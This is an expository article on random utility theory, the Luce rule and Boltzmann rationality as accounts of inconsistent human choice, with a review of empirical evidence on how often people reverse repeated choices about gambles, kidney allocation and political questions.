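# Random utility theory and Boltzmann rationality as psychological accounts of noisy human choice

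## What random utility and Boltzmann models say about inconsistent choices

Random utility theory is a family of mathematical models in which each option has a fixed utility, a number for how much a person values it, plus a small random error that varies from one moment to the next. The person picks the option with the highest total at that moment, so the same person can face the same options twice and choose differently. Boltzmann rationality, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics, is a closely related formula for the probability of each choice. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers use these models to explain why people are inconsistent. The error matters most when two utilities are close together, so a person should waver often between two similar coffees but hardly ever between a coffee and a glass of vinegar.

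### One inconsistent person and a divided group

Suppose one person chooses between A and B ten times and picks A seven times. Suppose also that ten other people choose once each and seven pick A, but each of them would give the same answer every time they were asked. A is chosen 70% of the time in both cases, but only the first case involves noisy choice, since the ten people consistently disagree with one another.

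Asking the same question twice distinguishes the two cases. If the single chooser has a constant 70% chance of picking A, they will pick A both times 49% of the time, pick B both times 9% of the time, and switch 42% of the time. This last figure is the reversal rate, the share of repeated pair choices in which the second answer differs from the first. It is zero for the group because nobody switches.

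Economists who study demand often have only one choice from each person, and they have often read the random term as a measure of the analyst's ignorance. If one commuter always takes the bus and another always drives, for reasons that no survey recorded, the choice probability reflects differences between them that the analyst cannot see. The economist Daniel McFadden, writing in ACCESS Magazine, described choice probabilities as the result of a distribution of tastes, in which the costs of the alternatives set the point where people switch from one to another. In the abstract of his Nobel lecture, McFadden (2000) noted that older consumer theory had attributed deviations to errors in the data and had left out unobserved factors "within or across individual agents". That phrase covers both variation in one person's choices and differences between people. In psychology and experimental economics,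 as He and Natenzon (2023) point out in *Moderate Utility*, a choice probability describes variability in the choices of one individual.

The equations can be identical under both readings. A model that fits a group's choices well may therefore provide no evidence about whether any member is inconsistent.

### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone attributed inconsistent choices to randomness within the chooser. It was already well known in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, that an observer who repeatedly compares the same two weights does not always call the same one heavier. Thurstone concluded that the impression made by each weight fluctuates from one comparison to the next, and the observer picks whichever weight feels heavier at the time. He thought the same account would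 hold for judgments of the excellence of handwriting and for opinions on public issues.

Each object has a typical impression, which fixes its place on a psychological scale, and a spread around it, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion. An ambiguous object has a large spread. In full, the law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two objects, σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The term x₁₂ comes from the data. It is the point on a standard normal curve below which lies the observed proportion of judgments in favour of object 1.

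If every pair of objects had its own correlation there would always be more unknowns than observations, so Thurstone worked through five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, gives all objects the same dispersion and sets the correlation to zero. With the dispersion as the unit of measurement, the law shrinks to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂. Turned round, it gives a choice probability, the chance that a given person picks a given option from a given set on one occasion:

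P(A over B) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For the person who picks A seven times out of ten, x₁₂ is 0.52 and the two options lie 0.74 dispersions apart. If the person picked A nine times out of ten, the options would be 1.81 dispersions apart, and at ninety-nine times out of a hundred they would be 3.29 apart. The noise is graded, meaning that errors become less frequent as the difference in utility grows. For pairs, this is also what economists call a Fechner model, in which a random error with a fixed distribution is added to the utility difference.

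Ten choices are too few for such a calculation to be reliable. Someone with no preference would pick A seven or more times in about 17% of runs of ten. Thurstone had in mind an observer who makes several hundred judgments of each pair.

Thurstone was cautious about what the scale represents. If it had any physical reality, he wrote, "we certainly have not the remotest idea what it may be like". He defined the scale by spacing the objects so that the impressions of any one object form a normal curve. The theory is still testable under this definition, because spacings that produce a normal curve for one object must also produce normal curves for its neighbours. He suggested trying triangular and other distributions to see which left the smallest errors.

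The correlation term represents fluctuations that the two impressions share. A judge in a generous mood, for example, sees more merit than usual in both specimens of handwriting. If the mood raises both impressions equally, it doesn't change which specimen the judge prefers, however large the effect. Only fluctuations that move one impression relative to the other can affect the choice.

Thurstone extended the law of comparative judgment from a single observer to groups in which each person judges each pair once. He acknowledged that the normal curve, which is part of the scale's definition for one observer, becomes an assumption about how people differ when the law is applied to a group. He thought this assumption was safe "if the group is not split in some curious way".

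In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone put the extension to what he called a rather severe test. He asked 239 Chicago undergraduates which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs that 21 groups make. Case V reproduced the observed proportions with an average discrepancy of three percentage points. Thurstone took this as a success for the law, and the law did describe the group well. But the result is almost no evidence of noise within a person, since 239 perfectly consistent students with varied attitudes could have produced the same table. The worst fit, six points, was for comparisons involving Jews. Thurstone's explanation was that 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the rest, so attitudes may have formed two clusters, which would be disagreement between students rather than noise within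 each one.

The questionnaire repeated 21 of the pairs, scattered so that students would have trouble recalling their first answers. The group's proportions changed by about two percentage points between the first and second answers. But a student who switches from A to B cancels out one who switches from B to A, so many students could have switched even though the proportions changed little.

### Luce's axiom and the Gumbel error

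Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, took another route in 1959. He made no assumption about impressions and instead put a constraint on choice probabilities themselves. Take a large set of options T and a smaller set S inside it. Luce's choice axiom requires that

P(i from S) = P(i from T) / Σ P(j from T), with the sum running over the options j in S.

Removing options from the menu, in other words, leaves the relative odds of the others as they were. If someone picks coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and milk 20%, then on a day without milk the odds of coffee against tea must still be five to three, and coffee's share rises to 62.5%. (Near-duplicate options cause the axiom trouble.)

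The axiom leads directly to a ratio rule. Give each option a positive weight v, for which its probability in the full set will do, and

P(i from S) = vᵢ / Σ vⱼ

for every set S. This is the Luce rule: an option's choice probability is proportional to a fixed positive weight. Only the ratios of the weights matter, since doubling all of them changes nothing. Economists know the same rule as multinomial logit, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, describe it as extensively used in economics and other fields.

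Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of choosing A over C must equal the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C, which can be tested against people's choices. A person who picks A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time, should pick A over C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5% of the time. Thurstone's Case V predicts 85.3% from the same percentages. Distinguishing the two predictions would take thousands of repeated choices.

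Yellott (1977) explained this closeness in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. In Thurstone's model, each option has a fixed utility u plus an independent random error, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Models in which people pick the option with the highest utility, and each utility is partly random, are called random utility models. If the errors follow a Gumbel, or double exponential, distribution instead of a normal one, the chance of an error below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ), and the choices obey the Luce rule exactly, with weights v = eᵘ.

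The proof, which Yellott credits to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley, amounts to a race. One can write a Gumbel error as −log Y, where Y is an exponential waiting time, the kind that describes radioactive decay. The option with the highest value of u − log Y is also the option with the lowest value of Y/v. Each Y/v is itself an exponential waiting time, and an option with a larger weight tends to finish sooner. The chance that option i finishes first is

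∫ vᵢ e^(−vᵢy) × Π e^(−vⱼy) dy = vᵢ / Σ vⱼ

where the integral runs over all times y from zero upwards and the product over all the rival options j. The integrand is the chance that i finishes at time y while every rival is still running.

The Gumbel distribution has a long right tail and describes the largest of many random values, so statisticians also call it an extreme-value distribution. Introspection did not suggest it as a model of errors in choice, but Yellott gave a reason for singling it out. Suppose someone may take one drink from a menu of one coffee, one tea and one milk, or from a menu of ten identical servings of each. The chance of choosing coffee should be the same for both menus. If every serving gets its own independent error, only Gumbel errors guarantee this. With normal errors, the best of ten servings varies less than a single serving, so the underlying preference matters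 more as the menu grows.

Choices can reveal only a limited amount about the psychology behind them. Yellott proved that, for choices between two options, error distributions other than the Gumbel also reproduce the Luce rule. With three options, only the Gumbel does, provided that the errors are independent. If the errors may be correlated, as in Thurstone's example of the generous judge, choices cannot identify the error distribution at all.

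### The Boltzmann form and the rationality parameter

Boltzmann rationality is the Luce rule with the weights written as exp(β × utility):

P(i from S) = exp(βuᵢ) / Σ exp(βuⱼ)

The rationality parameter β sets how sharply choice follows utility. The person chooses at random when β is zero, and the probability of taking the best option approaches certainty as β grows without limit. In random utility theory, β is the inverse of the size of the error, so tripling β has the same effect as shrinking every Gumbel error to a third of its size.

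With two options the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

The log-odds of choosing A over B, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), are then β(u_A − u_B). This is the Bradley–Terry model, the Luce rule for pairs, in which the log-odds equal the difference between the options' scores. Here, an option's score is β times its utility.

The table describes a person for whom option A has a utility one unit higher than option B. For each of three values of β, it shows the chance of picking A, the reversal rate if the person's two choices are independent, and the effect of doubling the utility gap.

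| β | Picks A, gap of 1 | Reversal rate, gap of 1 | Picks A, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 99.8% |

A person with β of 0.5 and a gap of 2 chooses A 73% of the time, and so does a person with β of 1 and a gap of 1, because the formula contains β and utility only as a product. Choices can therefore identify only that product. For a person who picks A seven times in ten, the product is about 0.85. That person could be a careful chooser with a faint preference (β of 3, gap of 0.28) or a careless one with a strong preference (β of 0.5, gap of 1.7), and more choices between A and B would not show which. Thurstone's model has the same property. Yellott showed that a Case V model with any error variance makes the same predictions as one with variance 1 once its scale values are divided by a suitable constant.

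Choices alone don't determine even the sign of β. Someone who tries to get the worst option, with β of −1, chooses each option with the same probability as someone with β of 1 and the sign of every utility reversed.

As long as β stays the same, an analyst can still use a person's choices to infer the ratio of one utility difference to another. If the difference between A and B is twice the difference between C and D, the person's preference for A over B is twice as strong as their preference for C over D. Comparing strength of preference between two people, or in one person before and after a sleepless night, requires information beyond the choices themselves.

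### Maximum entropy and the cost of deliberation

The Boltzmann form became standard among researchers who want machines to learn what people value by watching what they do. These researchers call the inferred utility a reward. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the Boltzmann form the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act in line with human values. Part of the appeal is convenience. To learn from a choice, a machine needs the probability of that choice under each candidate reward, and the formula gives this probability for any set of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, applied it to comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections of a robot's arm, and switching a robot off, which they treated as a choice between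 switching it off and doing nothing.

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model using Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many sets of choice probabilities would produce that shortfall. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the observer should choose the most spread-out set, because any other would assume information the observer does not have. This set is the Boltzmann distribution, with a β that falls as ε rises.

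This argument is about what an observer should assume, and it doesn't establish how people actually choose. When two options have unequal rewards, the average shortfall already determines how often the person picks the better one, so maximising entropy adds nothing. The argument also doesn't explain why β should stay the same from one pair to the next. A person whose average shortfall is always 0.1 picks the better option 90% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, which corresponds to a β of about 2.2, and 95% of the time when they differ by 2, which corresponds to a β of about 1.5.

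Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed a more psychological justification, based on the effort of finding the best option, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list among the standard ones. In a simple version, the person starts out ready to choose at random, and departing from randomness takes effort. The model represents this effort as a penalty of 1/β per unit of relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Maximising expected utility minus this penalty yields the Boltzmann formula. A high β then means that thinking takes little effort. If this account is right, β should drop when a person is tired or hurried, and it depends on the situation as much as on the person.

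Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that the Boltzmann formula describes people well. They point to framing effects and loss aversion, which push choices in a consistent direction. Random error around a fixed utility cannot represent a mistake that a person makes every time.

### Where the randomness enters

A person might choose inconsistently because something varies while their preferences form, while they work out what each option is worth, or while they carry out the choice. Suppose someone is offered either £40 for certain or an even chance of £100.

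Perhaps this person is cautious on some mornings and bold on others, so the £40 is the better option for them on a cautious morning and the gamble is better on a bold one. In a random preference model, the person draws one complete set of preferences on each occasion and follows it without error. Or perhaps the person's attitude to risk never changes, but weighing a gamble against a sure sum is hard and their estimate comes out too high or too low. The Fechner model treats this as graded noise, and most users of the Boltzmann formula have something like it in mind. Or perhaps the person knows that the gamble is better but clicks on the wrong button. Economists call such a lapse a tremble and model it as a constant probability of choosing at random, whatever the options are.

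A choice between £40 and £45, both certain, helps to tell these explanations apart. Someone who draws a fresh set of preferences each morning will always take the £45, provided that all of those preferences favour more money. Someone who trembles, choosing at random, on 4% of occasions will take the £40 2% of the time, and will make mistakes at the same rate on every other clear-cut choice. The Boltzmann formula can give an implausible prediction here. Five pounds may be a small difference in utility, and if β times that difference is 0.5, the formula predicts that the person will take the smaller sum 38% of the time, which hardly anyone would do. Errors in working out values depend on how hard the comparison is as well as how much is at stake, but the formula accounts only for the stake.

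The Luce rule alone does not show at which stage of a choice randomness enters. Drawing a separate error for every option on every occasion is mathematically the same as drawing a complete ranking of the options, so the Gumbel model can describe either noisy valuation or changing preferences. The same person's choices may also have more than one source of randomness.

### Four testable claims

Taken as psychology, the Boltzmann model commits its users to four claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

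*Repeated choices are independent draws with a constant probability.* Once that probability is known, someone's last answer should not help predict the next one. Memory, a wish to appear consistent, or slow drift in the probability would violate this. For example, someone whose chance of picking A is 90% in half of weeks and 50% in the other half picks A 70% of the time overall. If they are asked twice within the same week, their answers differ 34% of the time, compared with 42% if the probability were a constant 70%.

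*Error falls with strength of preference along a fixed curve.* With β at 1, people must choose the higher-utility option 73%, 88% and 95% of the time when the utility gaps are 1, 2 and 3. The test is circular if a researcher measures strength of preference by choice frequency and then finds that choice frequency follows it. To avoid this, either the measure must come from elsewhere, such as ratings or sums of money, or the test must use several pairs at once. For example, if people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the model predicts that they will choose A over C 84.5% of the time.

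*Noise does not depend on other features of the options or on the menu.* Two pairs with the same utility gap should produce the same error rate, even if the options in one pair are very similar and those in the other are hard to compare. He and Natenzon study a rival model, which the psychologist Halff proposed in 1976, that divides the utility gap by a measure of the distance between the options. Under that model, two pairs with equal gaps can differ greatly in how often people reverse their choices.

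If a single β describes a person, it should stay the same across days, tasks and kinds of question. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of empirical research, gives reason to doubt this. It judges that the variance of the random part is unlikely to be constant between people, within a person, or across time periods and locations. Since choices reveal only the product of β and utility, a change in behaviour could come from either. To separate them, researchers can give the same person the same set of pairs under two conditions. If only β has changed, the log-odds for every pair will shrink or grow by the same factor.

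## How often people reverse their own choices and judgements

Researchers measure how inconsistent a person is by asking the same question twice and comparing the answers, which psychologists call a test–retest design. People choosing between two gambles, or between two political candidates with several attributes each, change their answer roughly 20% to 30% of the time, but they almost never do so on easy questions.

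### What can spoil a retest

A changed answer is evidence of noise only if nothing else explains it. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, set out three conditions a retest must meet to isolate noise. Nothing between the two occasions may give the person a reason to answer differently. The person must have forgotten both the question and their first answer. The people who drop out before the second occasion and those who stay must be equally consistent.

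These conditions are hard to meet all at once. If people are asked again after five minutes, they have had little reason to change their minds, but they may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After six months they have probably forgotten it, but some have changed their minds for good reasons and others no longer reply to the researchers.

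One solution is to ask the question twice in one sitting, with several similar questions in between. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, surveyed 9,472 people and relied mainly on this design. Nobody mentioned seeing a repeated question, even when asked to explain their choices in their own words. But people could have recognised a question without mentioning it, so memory may still play some part.

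Repetition can also change how people choose. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, gave people the same 50 choices between gambles four times in one session. People became more consistent as the session went on, but no better at picking the gamble with the higher average payout. Their choices increasingly fitted simple rules of thumb, so they may have settled on a shortcut instead of getting closer to what they valued.

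Preceding questions can also affect people's answers. *How stable are moral judgements* (2024) describes surveys in 2008, 2014 and 2021 that asked Norwegian doctors whether patients should get lower priority if their lifestyle contributed to their illness. About 17% agreed in 2008 and 14% in 2021, but the share was roughly twice as high in 2014. In that year only, the doctors first read three stories about choosing between two patients, such as a smoker and someone with a congenital lung disease who both need a transplant. The stories may have made doctors more willing to agree, although the 2014 sample also differed in age and sex from Norwegian doctors in general. As with Thurstone's repeated questionnaire, these are group shares, so we can't tell from them how many individual doctors changed their answers.

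### From a reversal rate to a choice probability

Suppose a person picks A with probability p every time, and their first answer has no influence on their second. They switch from A to B with probability p(1 − p), and from B to A with the same probability, so

reversal rate = 2p(1 − p)

The formula can be turned round. If R is the reversal rate, the probability of the person's more frequent answer is

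p = (1 + √(1 − 2R)) / 2

A reversal rate of 18% gives √0.64 = 0.8, so p = 0.9. The reversal rate is nearly double the 10% share of unusual answers because a reversal occurs when either of the two answers is unusual, but not both.

| Probability of the usual answer | Reversal rate | β × utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 48% | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 32% | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 2.20 |
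| 0.99 | 2% | 4.60 |

Reversal rates do little to distinguish indifference from a weak preference, since the rate drops by only two percentage points as the probability of choosing the preferred option rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This calculation assumes that the two answers are independent. Wilcox (2018) tested that assumption in *Conditional independence in a binary choice experiment* and could not reject it, within the limits of the experiment's power.

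The formula applies to one person and one question, but most published rates average over many of both. If a questionnaire has a reversal rate of 18%, everyone might have a p of 0.9 on every question. Or people might answer 64% of the questions the same way every time and choose at random on the other 36%, reversing half of those, so that p is always either 1 or 0.5. Asking every question a third time would not distinguish the two cases, because both predict the same pattern of switches. A fourth round would, because people would split their answers two against two on about 5% of questions in the first case and 13.5% in the second.

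Many psychologists instead report a test–retest correlation, which measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another and so depends on how much they differ. If everyone in a group has a 90% chance of answering yes each time, the reversal rate is 18%, but the correlation between first and second answers is zero because there are no lasting differences between people. If half the group has a 90% chance of answering yes and the other half a 90% chance of answering no, the reversal rate is still 18%, but the correlation is 0.64, only because the two halves tend to give different answers.

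### Choices between gambles

Researchers have been finding inconsistent choices between gambles since the early 1950s. In *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, Camerer (1989) gave MBA students 12 choices between pairs of gambles and then repeated one of the 12. Of the 348 students whose repeated answers Camerer analysed, 31.6% reversed their choice. Camerer called this rate "distressingly close" to the 50% that random choice would produce, though similar to the 26.5% that Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden had reported in 1987. Students who played one of the gambles for money reversed about as often as those who received a flat fee.

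Camerer's pairs were hard to choose between. In two-thirds of them, both gambles had the same average payout, so students had little basis for choosing except their attitude to risk. They also had to pick one gamble even if they were indifferent.

Reversals were more common when the two presentations were further apart. The rate was 13.3% among the 30 students who saw the repeat immediately, and 24.1% among the 112 who saw at most three other pairs in between. These figures imply that about 35% of the remaining students reversed. Camerer thought memory was part of the reason. If so, the immediate repeats understate the noise. But a slow drift in preferences would produce the same pattern.

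Each of Camerer's students repeated only one pair, too few to estimate how consistent any one student was. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked each participant about the same 100 pairs on two separate occasions. They wanted to compare expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, with several of its generalisations. With so many repeats, a researcher can also calculate each person's reversal rate.

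In the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, any two of a person's four answers to the same pair of gambles differed 19.3% of the time on average. This excludes three pairs in which one gamble was clearly better, and 11 people who did not reliably choose the better gamble in those pairs. As in Camerer's data, reversals were more common when the repeats were further apart. Showing the gambles in the same order as before made no difference to the reversal rate, so the preceding gambles do not seem to cause the reversals.

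In John Hey's 2001 experiment, which used a larger version of the same set of gambles, the reversal rate was only 10.2%. Hey compared only neighbouring rounds, which probably explains part of the difference. Reversal rates for gambles range from about 10% to 32%, depending on the spacing of the repeats, the difficulty of the pairs and the people choosing.

### Kidney allocation and other moral choices

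Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people online for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and invited them to ten sessions of 60 scenarios each over two weeks. In Study Two, the patients could differ in years of life gained, number of elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they would be able to work after the transplant, and weight.

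Six scenarios appeared once in every session of Study One and twice in every session of Study Two, so a participant in Study Two could judge the same two patients up to 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to spot. They designed three of the scenarios to divide opinion and three to have an obvious answer. For each scenario, they measured response stability, the share of presentations on which a participant gave their own more frequent answer.

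| Study Two scenario | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |

In the second controversial scenario, the answers split 53 to 47, but participants gave their own usual answer 86% of the time on average. If everyone had chosen the more popular patient with a probability of 53% on each of 20 presentations, this average would have been about 59%. It would have been above 53% because random answers rarely split evenly, and a participant's usual answer is whichever one they gave more often. So most of the division came from people who consistently disagreed with one another.

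The formula converts 86% stability to a reversal rate of 24%, rather than 14%, if everyone is equally stable. But individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Allowing for that spread, two randomly chosen answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time. People were therefore about as inconsistent on these life-and-death choices as Spicer and colleagues' participants were on small gambles.

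Only 5 of the 52 people in the final analysis of Study Two were perfectly stable on all six scenarios. In Study One, stability was 90% to 95% on the three scenarios that the researchers had meant to be controversial, but participants largely agreed about two of them. The researchers excluded anyone who gave fewer than 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 of 30 people in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two. If inconsistent people were more likely to give up, the results overstate how stable people are.

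Haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. On the controversial scenarios, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. In the second controversial scenario, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer. Slips of the finger do not explain it well either. In Study Two, a message asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

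Boerstler and colleagues found more support for the idea that people wavered when the patients seemed about equally deserving. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to give every patient a priority score. On the controversial scenarios, people's choices were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (correlation 0.43). This test is partly circular, because the scores come from choices that include the repeated ones.

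The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers. In Study Two, two models of the same person agreed on 80% to 83% of all possible pairs of patients, depending on the type of model. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error, two models of the same simulated person agreed on only about 89% of pairs, because sixty choices are too few to determine a model exactly. Limited data could therefore explain more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions.

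Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people's judgements are unstable in sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether someone should cause one death to save several other people. In that research, 288 people, nearly all from the UK, rated six dilemmas on a seven-point scale and rated them again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.66. On average, 49% of people changed their rating of a given dilemma, but only 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The 14% is the closest figure to a reversal rate, but it leaves out another 11% who moved to or from the neutral midpoint.

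Of these people, 241 rated the dilemmas a third time. Those who had changed an answer once were more likely than others to change it again, whereas anyone who had changed their mind for a lasting reason should have kept their new view. This is expected if answers are independent draws, because after a switch the latest answer is equally likely to be the person's usual one or their unusual one, so the chance of switching again is 50% whatever the value of p. Fewer than a fifth of the changes from one side to the other came from people who said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind.

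### Political opinions and non-attitudes

Clayton and colleagues reran eight political science experiments in which people choose between two options with several attributes each, such as candidates, immigrants or climate agreements. Each person made five choices and then repeated the first one with the positions of the two options swapped. On average, 23% chose the other option the second time, with a range of 19% to 27% across the eight experiments.

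Another survey repeated its questions after about a week. Agreement was 79.5% for choices between candidates and between 87% and 97% for three ordinary questions about party and policy. People were about as consistent after a week as after a few moments, although the questionnaires differed. If real changes of mind caused most reversals, agreement should have been noticeably lower after a week.

Jenke and King found an average reversal rate of 23.0% across 53 surveys, most of which also asked people to choose between options with several attributes. They compared this with a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York, who reported their choice of candidate in two interviews a month apart. Between 11% and 33% changed their answer. The range is wide because Jenke and King allowed for the people who dropped out.

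The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on major political issues and answer more or less at random. He called these answers non-attitudes. In a random utility model, such a person has no utility gap between the two answers, so the probability p of giving either one is 0.5. If non-attitudes caused every reversal in Jenke and King's surveys, 46% of people would be answering at random and the other 54% would always give the same answer.

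Christopher Achen and others replied that most people have stable opinions but that flawed survey questions measure them badly. Political elites, however, give much more stable answers than the general public to the same questions, which is hard to explain if the questions are at fault.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) wrote that only about half of people give the same answer when they are asked the same question again, illustrating this with interviews six months apart. Such figures are not comparable with reversal rates for pairs when a question offers more than two answers. They suggested that people have several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer according to whichever ones come to mind. This resembles Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions, in that a person has real views but the balance between them varies from one occasion to the next.

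Jenke and King do not think non-attitudes or flawed questions are the main cause. Against Converse, they cite thousands of studies that find systematic patterns in people's opinions, which would be hard to explain if people answered at random. To test the effect of flawed questions, they compared four questions from the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, with improved versions. One of the originals asked two things at once. The improved wording slightly raised the reversal rate for two questions and lowered it somewhat more for the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

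They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Bad wording that pushes people towards one answer equally on both occasions will not cause reversals. The mood of Thurstone's generous judge cancels out in the same way. Jenke and King attribute much of the inconsistency to randomness in human decision-making itself.

Four rewritten questions cover only a few of the ways wording can go wrong. The type of question clearly does matter, since Clayton and colleagues found much higher agreement on ordinary questions than on choices between candidates with many attributes. People may have a settled view on the size of government but not on how to weigh that issue against a candidate's experience.

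### One reversal rate, several kinds of noise

Different kinds of noise can produce the same reversal rate for a single pair of options, so the rate alone does not identify the kind of noise. Take the choice between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100. A person with a fixed attitude to risk and graded noise will have a reversal rate of 18% if β times the utility gap is 2.2. A person who always prefers the £40 but trembles, choosing at random, on 20% of occasions will have the same rate, because they will take the gamble on half of those occasions, or 10% of the time overall. Someone who draws cautious preferences on 90% of mornings and bold ones on the rest will also have this rate if the two choices are on different mornings.

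Reversal rates also miss any mistake that a person makes every time, such as always overestimating the chance of winning.

Clayton and colleagues use the same formula to correct survey results for noise, but they interpret it differently. They assume that each person has a definite preference and reports the opposite with a fixed probability, about 15% when agreement is 75%. They treat this probability as roughly constant throughout a survey because, in realistic questions, agreement hardly varied with how different the two options were. That would make the errors more like trembles than graded noise. The kidney data do not fit this pattern, because the same people, in the same sessions, reversed about 20% of their answers to the controversial scenarios and only 1% or 2% to the others.

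## Whether inconsistency falls as preferences become stronger

In experiments with bets, lotteries and the lengths of lines, people choose more consistently as the difference in value between the options grows. Economists call this a strength-of-preference effect, and it is the central prediction of models with graded noise. Testing it requires care because researchers cannot observe strength of preference directly and usually have to infer it from choices.

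### Avoiding a circular test

A test is circular if the utility gaps come from the same choices they are meant to explain. Fitting utilities to many overlapping pairs at once, as in the kidney allocation study by Boerstler and colleagues, reduces this problem but does not remove it, so the study offers only limited support.

One remedy is to estimate a person's utilities from one set of questions and test for the effect with another set. The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee did this at Harvard in 1949 (*An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, 1951). They offered ten students and five National Guardsmen a long series of small bets on poker dice. Players who accepted a bet won a stated prize if their roll beat a displayed hand, and lost five cents if it didn't. Players accepted a bet gradually more often as its prize increased, and Mosteller and Nogee followed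 Thurstone in treating a player as indifferent at the prize they accepted half the time. From these points they estimated a utility curve for money for every player except one student, whose choices were too erratic.

Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets, which involved two hands at once. They wrote that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". The errors may have come from the estimated utilities rather than the model of noise. Moscati explains in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that the utilities were right only if players correctly understood odds such as 1 to 20.24 and took no pleasure in gambling itself.

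### Lotteries with separately estimated utilities

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of this kind. In their first experiment, 103 students in Zurich chose between pairs of lotteries, each with four equally likely payouts. Twenty pairs appeared only once. The researchers used these to estimate each student's attitude to risk, and from that calculated the student's expected utility for any other lottery. To measure consistency, they showed another 37 pairs four times each, with other questions in between.

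Students did not make the same choice all four times in 18.8% of the 3,811 combinations of student and pair. This is higher than a reversal rate would be, because a reversal rate compares only two answers, and four have more chances to differ. The published counts imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same student to the same pair would differ about 10% of the time, as in Hey's 2001 experiment.

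The labels "hard" and "easy" in the table come from an earlier experiment that supplied seven of the pairs. The "dominated" pair was a choice between 103 points and 98 points, both certain.

| Pairs | Difference in average payout, in points | Mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hard | 0 to 7.25 | 50.5% |
| 30 new | 1 to 45 | 16.2% |
| 2 easy | 15 and 50.5 | 1.5% |
| 1 dominated | 5 | 3.9% |

Across the 37 pairs, the rank correlation between average consistency and average utility gap was 0.71. Since the utilities came from other questions, this is good evidence that people choose more consistently when the difference in utility between the options is larger.

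The relationship is much weaker for individuals. In a regression where each observation was one student's answers to one pair, the utility gap explained only about 5% of the variation in consistency. Measurement error explains some of this weakness, because four answers are a crude measure of consistency and twenty choices give only a rough estimate of someone's attitude to risk. But the 0.71 describes averages over 103 people, so it doesn't measure how accurately a utility gap predicts one person's consistency.

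The dominated pair is an exception. Five extra points make little difference to utility, so if people added the same noise to every comparison, they should have wavered here about as often as on the hard pairs. Only four of the 103 students did. The assumption of equal noise fails here as it does in the choice between £40 and £45, which suggests that people hardly ever make mistakes when one option is plainly better in every respect, however small the advantage.

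### Lines of known length

Experimenters can also avoid circularity by setting the value of each option themselves, so that they don't have to estimate utility from choices. In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, Duffy and Smith (2023) paid people according to the length of the line they chose, so the longer line was always the right answer. Each of 119 people made 120 choices between two lines that they could view only one at a time, and the lengths differed by between 1 and 40 pixels. The chance of choosing the longer line rose gradually with the difference in length.

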